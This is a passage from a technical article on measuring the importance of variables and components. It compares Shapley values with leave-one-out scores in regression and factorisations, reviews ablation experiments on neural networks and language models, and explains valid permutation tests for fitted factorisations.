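The preprint prints γ²d² for the last entry, which cannot be right. When all the variables are identical, Y is (d − 1)γ times a single variable plus noise, so the variables explain γ²(d − 1)² in total. By efficiency and symmetry, each variable therefore gets γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten variables and γ = 1, X₁ gets 8.1 out of 81, while the printed formula gives it 100. A more general formula elsewhere in the preprint agrees with the corrected value.

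Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both scores can mislead. In case 2 the Shapley value of the only variable that matters approaches zero as the number of copies grows, and in case 4 a variable with no role in the equation gets a substantial share. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls the second problem "Shapley's joke" and proposes a different division that gives such variables nothing. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) also calls it undesirable for a variable to get credit as a stand-in for another.

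However, cases 2 and 4 describe the same data if β = (d − 1)γ, so no score calculated from the data can give X₁ full credit in one case and none in the other. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this for perfectly correlated variables, and prefer to say that the importance of X₁ cannot be estimated. The complaint is more justified when the correlation is strong but imperfect, because the data can then show which variable matters, but the Shapley value still splits the credit.

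The same thing can happen in a factorisation. In the four-unit example, unit 3 has a weight of zero on component 1, so component 1 gets no credit for explaining unit 3 without refitting. Refitting gives it about 0.57 out of the unit's 21, because trace 1 alone can predict a little of the unit's activity.

Williamson and Feng see the sharing as a strength because two identical variables that both predict the outcome get the same positive score instead of two zeros. Iooss and Prieur (2017) argue in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that an equitable division also makes a ranking easy to interpret, because the shares are never negative and add up to one. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system for choosing among existing AI models. A model's name and its written description each helped the system considerably when it had only one of them, but each added much less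 when the system already had the other. Leave-one-out scores obscured this overlap, and comparing them with Shapley values revealed it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question the axioms, which Shapley designed for players dividing a payoff. They see no reason for a measure of importance to depend on every possible submodel when most predict badly, or for importance to add up to a total, particularly when variables interact. They also find Shapley values hard to interpret. A leave-one-out score of 7.2 means that the error rises by 7.2 without the variable, but a Shapley value of 7.2 doesn't correspond to any single change to the model. They had already made the point about submodels in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), where they suggested weighting submodels by how well they predict. Their later article tries a version of this that also favours submodels whose variables are unrelated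 to the one of interest. In two simulated examples, this version came closer than ordinary leave-one-out to the score the variable would have had without correlation.

Much of this disagreement is about what the scores are for. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. Someone who already has X₃ gains nothing from X₁ or X₂, so the refitted leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 1. They propose scoring each variable by its minimum contribution over orders instead of its average, which also gives 0, 0 and 1 here. Du and colleagues' method is for people who want to know which measurements carry a signal. It gives each of two identical variables full credit for everything the pair explains, so the scores no longer add up to the total.

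For factorisations, the dependence on the number of copies is the more serious problem, since the analyst chooses how many components to fit. If a larger dictionary splits one pattern into ten similar components, each will look minor. Adding up their refitted Shapley values does not reliably fix this, because the sum can differ from the score the components would get if merged. For example, three identical variables each get a third of the credit, but if two of them are merged, the pair gets a half instead of two thirds. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* is therefore wrong to list as a property of Shapley values that a merged pair's score equals the sum of the two separate scores.

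### Combinations the model never meets

To test the use claim, that a network relies on a component, researchers can let v measure the network's behaviour instead of the reconstruction error. In the method Zheng and Raskutti describe for an SAE, the analyst sets the latents outside S to zero, decodes the rest and passes the result to the remaining layers.

Whether the two scores then differ depends on those layers. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that the effects of latents add up exactly if the rest of the computation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, across the activations being tested. Each latent would then have the same effect regardless of the order in which latents are removed, and leave-one-out would equal the Shapley value. To measure how far real language models depart from this, they removed random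 subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and recorded the model's response. They fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. It left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often only a little. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2 per cent.

Additivity held much less well for combinations of SAE directions used to steer a model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.59 for the additive model and 0.78 when the model included interactions between pairs. In a setting like that, a latent's leave-one-out score may be a poor predictor of its effect in other combinations, and its Shapley value averages effects that vary widely.

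Many of those combinations are also unlike anything in the network's training. A random order removes, on average, half of the other latents before it reaches a given one, so the later layers must process an activation vector that perhaps no text would produce. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe the same problem for regression. In one of their simulations, one variable is roughly three times the square of another. Varying the two independently produces pairs such as 0 and 27, which essentially never occur together, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable. Refitting the regression for each subset of variables avoids this, but retraining a language model for each subset of latents is impractical.

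Ma and colleagues limit the disruption by changing only the 16 selected latents and leaving everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When they removed half of each latent's contribution instead of all of it, the additive model ranked the combinations better in eight of nine settings. This is consistent with large removals making the network's parts interact more. A leave-one-out test keeps the model closer to normal conditions because it removes only one part, though removing a strong latent can still be a large change.

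### A fair division of a meaningless fit

The axioms specify how to divide v, but they don't require v to reflect any structure in the data. In the 100 by 100 table of noise, PCA components don't overlap, so the first has a Shapley value of about 400, the same as its leave-one-out score. If the analyst keeps all 100 components, their values satisfy all four axioms and add up to the table's entire energy, even though every component is noise.

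Nor can Shapley values settle which of several equally good factorisations is the right one. The two pairs of tables in the four-unit example have the same product and the same error, yet they lead to different divisions of the same total:

| | component 1 | component 2 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first pair, leave-one-out | 86 | 46 | 132 |
| first pair, Shapley | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| second pair, leave-one-out | 160 | 218 | 378 |
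| second pair, Shapley | 41 | 99 | 140 |

The Shapley values correct the totals, but an analyst would still report component 1 as the main pattern from the first pair and component 2 from the second. In the second pair, each component alone is worse than no model, component 1 by 78 and component 2 by 20. Their positive Shapley values come entirely from what each adds when the other is present.

Telling the factorisations apart requires a comparison with other components. Ma and colleagues compared the 16 latents with random mixtures of them that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the model's responses were closer to additive for the original latents than for the mixtures. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2 per cent for the latents and 12 per cent for the mixtures. This is some evidence that the learned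 directions suit the network's later computation better than arbitrary ones. It does not single out one dictionary, since an SAE trained from a different seed might do equally well.

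## Experiments that remove parts of trained neural networks

When Ma and colleagues removed latents, they measured the effect on a language model's behaviour rather than on reconstruction error. Researchers had been doing similar experiments on the units of neural networks for years. A formula gives the effect of any removal from a factorisation, because the contributions add up to the approximation. In a deep network, each layer transforms the output of earlier layers, so usually the only way to learn what a removal does is to run the network without the removed part.

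### Why effects do not add up

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two numbers, both equal to 1. Setting either number to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. If the output is instead the product of the two numbers, setting either one or both to zero lowers it to 0. The drops from zeroing each number separately add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, while the drop from zeroing both together is 1 in each network.

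MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely affects the answer, but replacing every word changes it. They suggest testing for such interactions by removing several parts together and comparing the effect with the sum of the separate effects, which takes little compute. A mismatch shows that the parts interact, but a match is less conclusive because several interactions could cancel out.

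In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed each of the 20 units in a small network's first hidden layer, one at a time, by setting the unit's incoming weights to zero. The intact network classified 94.6 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without unit 12 but by only 1.4 points without unit 6. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points, but the network got better at recognising fives.

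Unit 19 was easy to interpret because removing it mainly affected the digit 1, but this lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points. According to Meyes and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks that generalise well contain fewer such selective units than networks that memorise their training data. A unit that responds to one recognisable thing is therefore not necessarily important.

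Meyes and colleagues then removed units in pairs and found that this could cause more errors than the two separate removals combined. Without units 12 and 19, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had still recognised after either was removed alone. They concluded that some units represent the same features redundantly.

However, accuracy can show this pattern even when the units aren't redundant. Suppose the correct digit's score is 3 points ahead of its nearest rival, and two units each add 2 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct. Removing both leaves the correct digit 1 point behind. The effects on the lead add up, but only the joint removal causes an error.

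Drops in probability can also make components look redundant, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, removed two small pieces of a language model's weights that help it close the bracket in "< u , v >". The probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without the first piece, 0.243 without the second and 0.046 without both. The separate drops add up to 0.69, but the joint drop is only 0.50 and could not have exceeded 0.547. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no floor, the separate drops add up to about 3.2 and the joint drop is also about 3.2, so the two pieces barely interact on that scale.

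### What to put in the gap

A researcher who removes a unit has to give the next layer some number in its place. The main options are:

| method | replacement value |
|---|---|
| zero ablation | zero |
| mean ablation | the unit's average over a reference set of inputs |
| resample ablation | the unit's value on another input, chosen at random |
| counterfactual ablation | the unit's value on a matched input that differs in the detail under study |
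| optimal ablation | the constant that keeps the network's loss lowest |

The choice of replacement value matters even in the linear case. For unit 1 in the four-unit example, replacing the values with zeros gave a total squared error of 14, and replacing them with their mean gave 5. Replacing each value with one chosen at random from the same row gives 10 on average, twice the error of mean ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the original.

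In a deep network, the replacement can also disrupt later layers. Suppose a unit's activation h is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer computes max(0, h − 8), so the output is normally between 1 and 3. Mean ablation fixes the output at 2, while zero ablation lowers it to 0, a value it never normally takes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens), similarly describes zero ablation as removing both the average level and the variation around it, and mean ablation as removing only the variation.

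Setting a component's activation to zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing about training makes zero a neutral value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the network closer to its usual activations. Both methods also preserve any information that is constant across the reference set. If every reference sentence is in English, mean ablation will not reveal that a head helps the model to process English. The choice of reference inputs therefore affects which contributions the experiment can detect.

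Gentler methods can be less informative. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical forms of mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads, so the main tests used zeros. The study treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because more of the model had to be kept to maintain good performance. This was perhaps because zeroing irrelevant parts disrupted relevant ones in later layers. A finding is more convincing if it holds under several replacement values, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with means.

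### Later layers that compensate

The layers of a language model add their outputs to a shared running total, and the final step turns this total into a score for each possible next token. An attention head's direct effect is the amount its own output contributes to those scores. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the scores by exactly that amount.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Earlier work had found that some attention heads copy a name into the model's answer, and that "backup" heads do this mainly when the primary heads do not.

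Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They found that the remaining components compensated for the loss in all of these models. The compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

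They traced part of it to the normalisation step at the end of the model, which rescales the running total to a standard size. Suppose a head contributes 3 in one direction and the other parts contribute 4 at right angles to it, giving a total length of 5. The answer's score is the sum of the two contributions after each is divided by the total length, or 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Without the head, the length is 4, so the remaining contribution rises from 0.8 to 1. The score therefore falls by 0.4, although the head's direct effect was 0.6, so rescaling alone restores a third of the loss.

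Rushing and Nanda found a second mechanism in small sets of neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and have less to erase when the head is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that an intact network always has the capacity to compensate for a removed part. Suppose a later part always outputs 5 − 0.6h, where h is an attention head's output. If h is 10 on some prompt, zero ablation lowers h by 10 and the later part's output rises by 6. If the mean of h is 8, mean ablation lowers h by 2 and the later part's output rises by 1.2. The later part offsets 60 per cent of the direct effect both times, and the two methods differ only in the size of the change, or dose. An analyst who saw only the zero ablation might wrongly conclude that the later part had switched on in response to the damage.

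A small effect from removing a part is weak evidence that the network does not use it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by first removing the known circuit, the set of parts thought to perform a task, and then testing the remaining parts. Parts that had looked weak in the intact model mattered once the circuit was gone. The study recovered previously documented backup parts and found similar behaviour in several model architectures.

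A network can compensate for lost components much more if it is retrained. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. Each filter detects the same pattern at every position in an image. After retraining for one pass through the training data, the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct answer is among its five highest-ranked ones) was within 1 point of the original. They repeated the removal and retraining until only about 20 per cent of the layer's filters were left, and the network still recovered to within 4 points. As with refitting in a factorisation, the damage that remains after retraining measures only what the other parts could not learn to replace.

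### Shapley values for filters and experts

Shapley values give redundant parts some credit. In the network that outputs the larger of two equal numbers, each number has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of ½. In the network that multiplies them, the leave-one-out scores are 1 and the Shapley values are again ½.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean output, without retraining the network, and used two shortcuts to make the calculation feasible.

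The first was truncation. They removed filters from the full network in a random order and, once accuracy fell below a threshold, counted the contributions of all the remaining filters as zero. This made the calculation almost ten times faster, which suggests that about nine tenths of the removals in a typical order came after the network had effectively stopped working. The ranking therefore depends mostly on removals from networks that still have the great majority of their filters.

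The second was a bandit algorithm, which takes more samples where they are most informative. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find only the 100 highest-scoring filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once its score was clearly above or below the 100th-highest. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling.

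Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 destroyed almost all of it. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These results are good evidence that the network depends heavily on a tiny fraction of its filters and that Shapley values can identify them. They don't show that Shapley values were necessary, since a leave-one-out ranking might have found many of the same filters.

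Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, compared Shapley values with simpler rankings for finding filters that a network can do without. They removed the units of each layer one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and averaged the rise in test loss over all the removals, so a lower average means a better ranking. The CIFAR-10 results are for VGG16, an image classifier with an accuracy of 93.3 per cent before pruning.

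| ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| how often the unit is active | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| size of the unit's weights | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| gradient of the loss | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| gradient times activation | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the four simpler rankings were barely better than a random order, and the fourth was worse. Readers can see this only because the table includes a random order. The Shapley ranking did much better. For that ranking, Ancona and colleagues ordered units by their mean contribution plus twice the standard deviation across images, because they had noticed that a unit could help greatly on some images and do harm on others. Some of the advantage may come from adding the standard deviation. The advantage also shrank when they retrained the pruned networks on more data, as one would expect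 if networks can replace most of what they lose.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to three kinds of network. The first was a digit classifier with 200 hidden units. When they trained it with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 units reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the bottom 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50 per cent after they removed the top 40, so accuracy depended on more of the units.

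The second was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing a single expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on these tasks by 16 per cent, while removing the other seven in that layer did little harm.

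They then tested the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used to compute the scores. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, more than a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy by 14 per cent from about 65 per cent. Removing just one of the highest-ranked experts lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking clearly helps predict which experts matter on new problems. But comparing the top experts with the bottom ones does not show how unusual the top 40 are, because removing 40 random experts, 16 per cent of the total, might also be disastrous.

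The third network generated pictures of faces. Dixit and colleagues calculated each filter's Shapley value separately for every pixel, which gave a map of the filter's contribution. Filters in the first layer contributed to whole facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. This is the reverse of the usual order in image classifiers.

More recent work uses the scores to decide which parts to protect. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) trained a network on a series of tasks and, after each one, froze the filters with the highest Shapley values so that later training could not overwrite them. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet divided into 10 tasks, the final network reached 41.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.2 per cent for a rival method that stored 20,000 old images to reuse in training. The result shows that the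 complete procedure works well, but measuring how much the Shapley ranking contributes would require a comparison with freezing the same number of random filters.

Zheng and Raskutti's proposal to replace the average contribution with the minimum is harder to apply inside a network. The minimum identifies redundant parts correctly if a part that adds nothing to one set of parts also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition for input variables under standard assumptions, but have to assume it for latents and attention heads. The network that multiplies two numbers violates it, because each number adds nothing alone but accounts for the whole output once the other is present. Both minimum scores are therefore zero, although removing either number destroys the output. Ghorbani and Zou's truncation suggests a similar problem in Inception-v3. If a network with few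 filters doesn't work at all, adding any one filter doesn't improve it, so every filter's minimum is zero or less.

### Components learned for removal

The experiments above mostly removed units that the network's designers had defined. Two recent methods learn components with removal in mind.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) factorises a table of effects instead of a table of activations. Its method, CODEC, uses gradients to estimate how much each channel (the output of one filter) contributes to the network's top answer for each image. These estimates form a table Y, with one row per channel and one column per image, and a sparse autoencoder finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together. On the image classifier ResNet-50, this table was about as easy to reconstruct as the activations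 themselves, with an average explained variance of 0.85 compared with 0.84, so reconstruction error would have given no reason to prefer either one.

For each image category, Melander and colleagues found the component most correlated with it and removed that component's strongest channels. They needed to remove fewer channels to eliminate the category when the components came from contributions than when they came from activations. For the category "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching components, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other categories largely unaffected. The comparison with other categories shows that the damage was specific, which a fall in overall accuracy would not show.

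Parameter decomposition goes further by making removability part of the training objective. It factorises the network's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix is written as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each the product of a column and a row, C_k = a_kφ_k. A leftover term can absorb any difference between this sum and the original weights, so fitting the weights is easy. It is harder to find subcomponents such that the network needs only a few of them on any given input.

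Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* introduced stochastic parameter decomposition in 2025. The method uses a second network to predict how much each subcomponent matters for the current input. This prediction, called the causal importance g, lies between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the original network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Another penalty keeps the importances low. In one toy network built to represent five features, the method started with 20 subcomponents, matched one to each feature and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

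Varying the unneeded subcomponents separately is a much stricter test than deleting them all at once. Suppose a decomposition had a separate subcomponent for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone. Deleting all but the relevant one would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, even though the decomposition would be a lookup table. Turning some of the others partly back on would ruin the output. The test also discourages splitting one mechanism into many near-copies. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed roughly constant.

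Tests with random strengths can still miss serious failures. Suppose that of 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents, 50 each raise a score by 1 and 50 each lower it by 1. With independent random strengths between 0 and 1, the changes mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 3 of zero. Keeping only the 50 that lower the score reduces it by 50, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

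Braun and colleagues therefore added an adversarial search, which adjusts the strengths step by step to do as much damage as possible. They trained the decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters against both random and adversarial removals. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token.

One example shows why random removals were not enough. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, first without the adversarial search and then with it.

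| removal of the other subcomponents | 6 subcomponents kept | 150 subcomponents kept |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form a simple explanation in which one pathway carries the information that a princess is female and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. With parts missing, the prediction was better than the original model's, which suggests that those parts included some that normally favour other words. The adversarial search showed that the prediction also depends on what happens to many parts outside the explanation, even though complete and random removal had both seemed to confirm it. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in the many studies that test an explanation only by deleting everything outside it.

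The full decomposition only partly meets its own standard. The original model's average loss was 2.71, and the decomposed model's was 2.72 with every subcomponent at full strength. Random removals raised the decomposed model's loss to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised it to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12 per cent. Under adversarial removal, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they agree exactly, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

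Perfect robustness may not be the right goal, however. In the example with 100 subcomponents, each has only a small effect, so an analyst might reasonably call any one of them unimportant. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that strict robustness could rule out good explanations, and they have no firm answer for how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers would realistically perform.

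### Random controls and the use claim

Removing even random parts of a network often makes it perform worse, so the effect of removing chosen parts is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the effect of removing the same number of random parts. Ghorbani and Zou made this comparison by removing 20 random filters, and Ancona and colleagues made it by removing parts in random order. Repeating the random removal many times also gives a p-value for the damage caused by removing the chosen parts.

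Simple random selection can be too weak a control. If 30 of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters are critical, a random set of 20 will include at least one of them only about 3 per cent of the time. A crude ranking that favoured sensitive layers or strongly active filters might therefore beat it. Meyes and colleagues found that two layers of VGG-19 were much more sensitive to damage than the rest, and Delisle and Tan's results show that size can be very misleading. A better control uses random units from the same layers as the chosen ones, with similar typical activation.

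The same concern applies to one of Braun and colleagues' clearest findings. They removed different subcomponents of an attention layer's query weights, and only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The other removals are a useful control, but the subcomponent with the large effect also had the largest weights and was active on nearly every token. Its interactions with other weights are strongest at short distances, which is separate evidence for its role.

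With a suitable control, a large effect supports the use claim for the network, inputs and replacement value in the experiment. It provides little evidence about the dependence claim, because a network can need several units that never vary together. It is also weak evidence for the generation claim, because a network can rely on a component that merges two causes, as with the chemical compounds that always occur together. Units can also affect a network's output without having learned anything. When Ancona and colleagues deleted the units with negative Shapley values from untrained networks, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10 to 50 per cent in the best case.

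Even the claim that a network uses a learned component needs careful wording. Suppose a network relies on two directions in its activations, and a factorisation returns two mixtures of them. Removing either mixture will harm the network, while removing random directions will do much less harm if most of the activation space is unused. This result shows only that the network uses something that overlaps with the component. To argue that the network uses that particular component, a researcher has to compare it with other mixtures from the same subspace, as Ma and colleagues did.

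## Shuffling before and after the factorisation is fitted

Mudrik and colleagues compare the error of their voting model with the errors of randomised versions. The value of this comparison depends on what the analyst shuffles. Shuffling the learned tables makes almost any factorisation look real, including one of noise. Shuffling the data and refitting can give a valid test only if the shuffle breaks the relationships between units.

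### Why a fitted table beats its own shuffles

Suppose an analyst fits A and Φ, then gives each unit the profile of another unit chosen at random, without changing Φ. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times, finds that every shuffled version has a higher error than the original, and concludes that the profiles capture real structure.

This conclusion does not follow, because the fitting algorithm searched for the A with the lowest error on these data, given these traces. The shuffled table, πA, was one of the candidates, so it cannot have a lower error than the fitted A.

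For a least-squares fit with orthonormal traces, meaning that each trace has energy 1 and no two overlap, an exact formula gives the rise. The residual after the shuffle is R + (A − πA)Φ. At the best fit R has no overlap with any trace, so the energies of the two parts add up:

‖Y − πAΦ‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖A − πA‖².

Take one component and three units with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. The five other orders give:

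| shuffled weights | squared changes | rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −1, 2 | 2.25 + 0 + 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2, 0.5, −1 | 0 + 2.25 + 2.25 | 4.5 |
| −1, 0.5, 2 | 9 + 2.25 + 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 0.5, 2, −1 | 2.25 + 9 + 2.25 | 13.5 |
| −1, 2, 0.5 | 9 + 9 + 0 | 18 |

This calculation does not use the data, so the rises are the same whether the units are three brain cells that fire together or three rows of random numbers. With three units, one random shuffle in six restores the original order and ties with it. With ten units that have different profiles, one shuffle in 3.6 million ties, so the test rejects its null model almost every time.

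In the 100 by 100 table of noise from earlier sections, deleting the first principal component raises the error by about 400. Shuffling the component's weights raises it by about 800 on average, and nearly always by between 600 and 1,000. Shuffling increases the error twice as much because it removes the right values and also adds wrong ones. An analyst who ran 1,000 shuffles would report a very large effect, even though the component describes only noise.

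The test has the same flaw when the method uses a sparsity penalty. A sparse method minimises the error plus a penalty, such as the sum of the absolute values in A. Shuffling moves those values around without changing their sum, so πA has the same penalty as A. Since A has the lowest total, its error must be at least as low as that of πA. The same reasoning applies to constraints that shuffling preserves, such as non-negativity or a limit on the number of non-zero entries. The argument would fail for a penalty that treats units differently, such as one that favours similar profiles in neighbouring brain cells. It could also fail if the algorithm stopped far from the best fit, but then a lower error for πA would be evidence of bad optimisation.

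The test also cannot help to choose between factorisations with the same product, because (πAM)(M⁻¹Φ) equals πAΦ. In the four-unit example, exchanging the profiles of units 1 and 3 raises the error from 1 to 55 for both pairs of tables, although the two pairs put the units into different groups.

### Why reordering whole rows of the data changes nothing

To avoid this problem, an analyst might shuffle the data instead and refit. But if the shuffle moves whole rows of Y, so that each unit keeps its own values in their original order, the test fails in the opposite way, because reordering the units does not change how they vary together. If AΦ is the best approximation of Y, then for any row permutation π, πAΦ is the best approximation of πY, with the same error. Every shuffle therefore ties with the original, and p is 1 however strong the structure is.

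In practice the errors may differ slightly, because methods such as NMF start from random numbers and can stop at different solutions. The p-value then depends on how good a solution the original run happened to reach.

Shuffling whole columns, which keeps all the units' values for a sample together, has the same effect in any method that ignores sample order. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, lists this shuffle among possible null models for language-model activations and notes that it leaves every covariance between units unchanged.

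Row shuffles become informative when the analyst has a label from outside the factorisation, such as each neuron's brain region. Suppose four of ten neurons come from the visual cortex, and those four have the largest weights on component 1. Four neurons can be chosen from ten in 210 ways, so if region were unrelated to the weights, the probability of this match would be 1/210, or about 0.005. The analyst can shuffle the fitted profiles against the labels without refitting, because refitting would only return the same profiles in a different order. The labels must not have been used in the fit. The result supports the claim that the component is related to region, not the separate claim that the units vary together.

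### A test that can fail

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that a shuffle test is valid if the analyst computes the same statistic on the original data and on every shuffled version, and if the null hypothesis implies that shuffling does not change the probabilities of the results. Shuffling a fitted A violates the first condition, because the original gets the lowest error any A can achieve, while each shuffled version gets the error of an A optimised for a different order.

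A valid test of whether units vary together has four steps:

1. Fit the factorisation to Y and record the error.
2. Reorder the samples within each unit, using a separate random order for each unit.
3. Fit the factorisation to the shuffled table from scratch and record its error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and let b be the number of shuffled tables with an error no higher than the original's.

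The shuffle keeps every unit's values, and so its mean and energy, but breaks any connection between the units. Fitting noise lowers the error for both the shuffled tables and the original. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to repeat every choice that depended on the data. If the analyst used a rule to choose K or the strength of a penalty for Y, they have to apply the same rule to each shuffled table. Data that change smoothly over time need a different shuffle, because this one also destroys the smoothness.

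The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the original table is one of B + 1 equally likely orderings, so the probability that it ranks among the best b + 1 is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 1,000 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/1001. For 3 successes out of 1,000, p is 4/1001, or about 0.004, compared with 0.003 under the simpler rule b/B.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this small difference matters in two ways. With only 20 shuffles, an analyst who rejects whenever b/B is at most 0.05 will reject 2 in 21 true null hypotheses, almost twice the intended rate. Testing many hypotheses at once causes a more serious problem. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have b = 0 by chance. The rule b/B gives them p-values of exactly zero, which stay significant after any correction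 for the number of tests.

The same would happen to an analyst who tested each of the 73,728 latents in one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs. Around 74 meaningless latents would get a p-value of zero. With the correct formula and the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests, the analyst would need at least about 1.5 million shuffles for any latent to pass.

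Small tables limit the test too. Suppose two units both have the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 across four samples, and the analyst fits one component without an intercept. The fit is perfect, but it is also perfect when the second unit's values are reversed. Two of the 24 possible orders therefore fit perfectly. Even if the analyst tries every order, the lowest possible p is 2/24, or 0.083, so four samples are too few to establish even a perfect relationship.

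Restricting the shuffles can make the test invalid. Some researchers comparing two groups have used only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes half its members from each old one. Hemerik and Goeman warn that these produce too many false positives. Their proof applies only when the shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense, which requires that performing one allowed shuffle after another always gives an allowed shuffle. Balanced shuffles don't meet this requirement. Discarding shuffles that are too similar to the original order is risky for the same reason.

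### Parallel analysis

The best-known test of this kind is parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965 for choosing the number of components in PCA. It compares the components' eigenvalues, each of which is a component's energy divided by the number of samples. If every unit has variance 1, the eigenvalues average 1 across the possible components. The Kaiser criterion, a popular rule from 1960, therefore keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning one that explains more variance than a single unit has.

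This rule finds components in pure noise. For a large table of independent noise with N units and T samples, the top eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(N/T))².

With 50 units and 200 samples, the formula gives 1.5², or 2.25. The smallest eigenvalue is near 0.25, and about 22 of the 50 are above 1, so the Kaiser criterion would keep those components even though they are meaningless. For the 100 by 100 table the formula gives 4, which is why its first component had 4 per cent of the variance.

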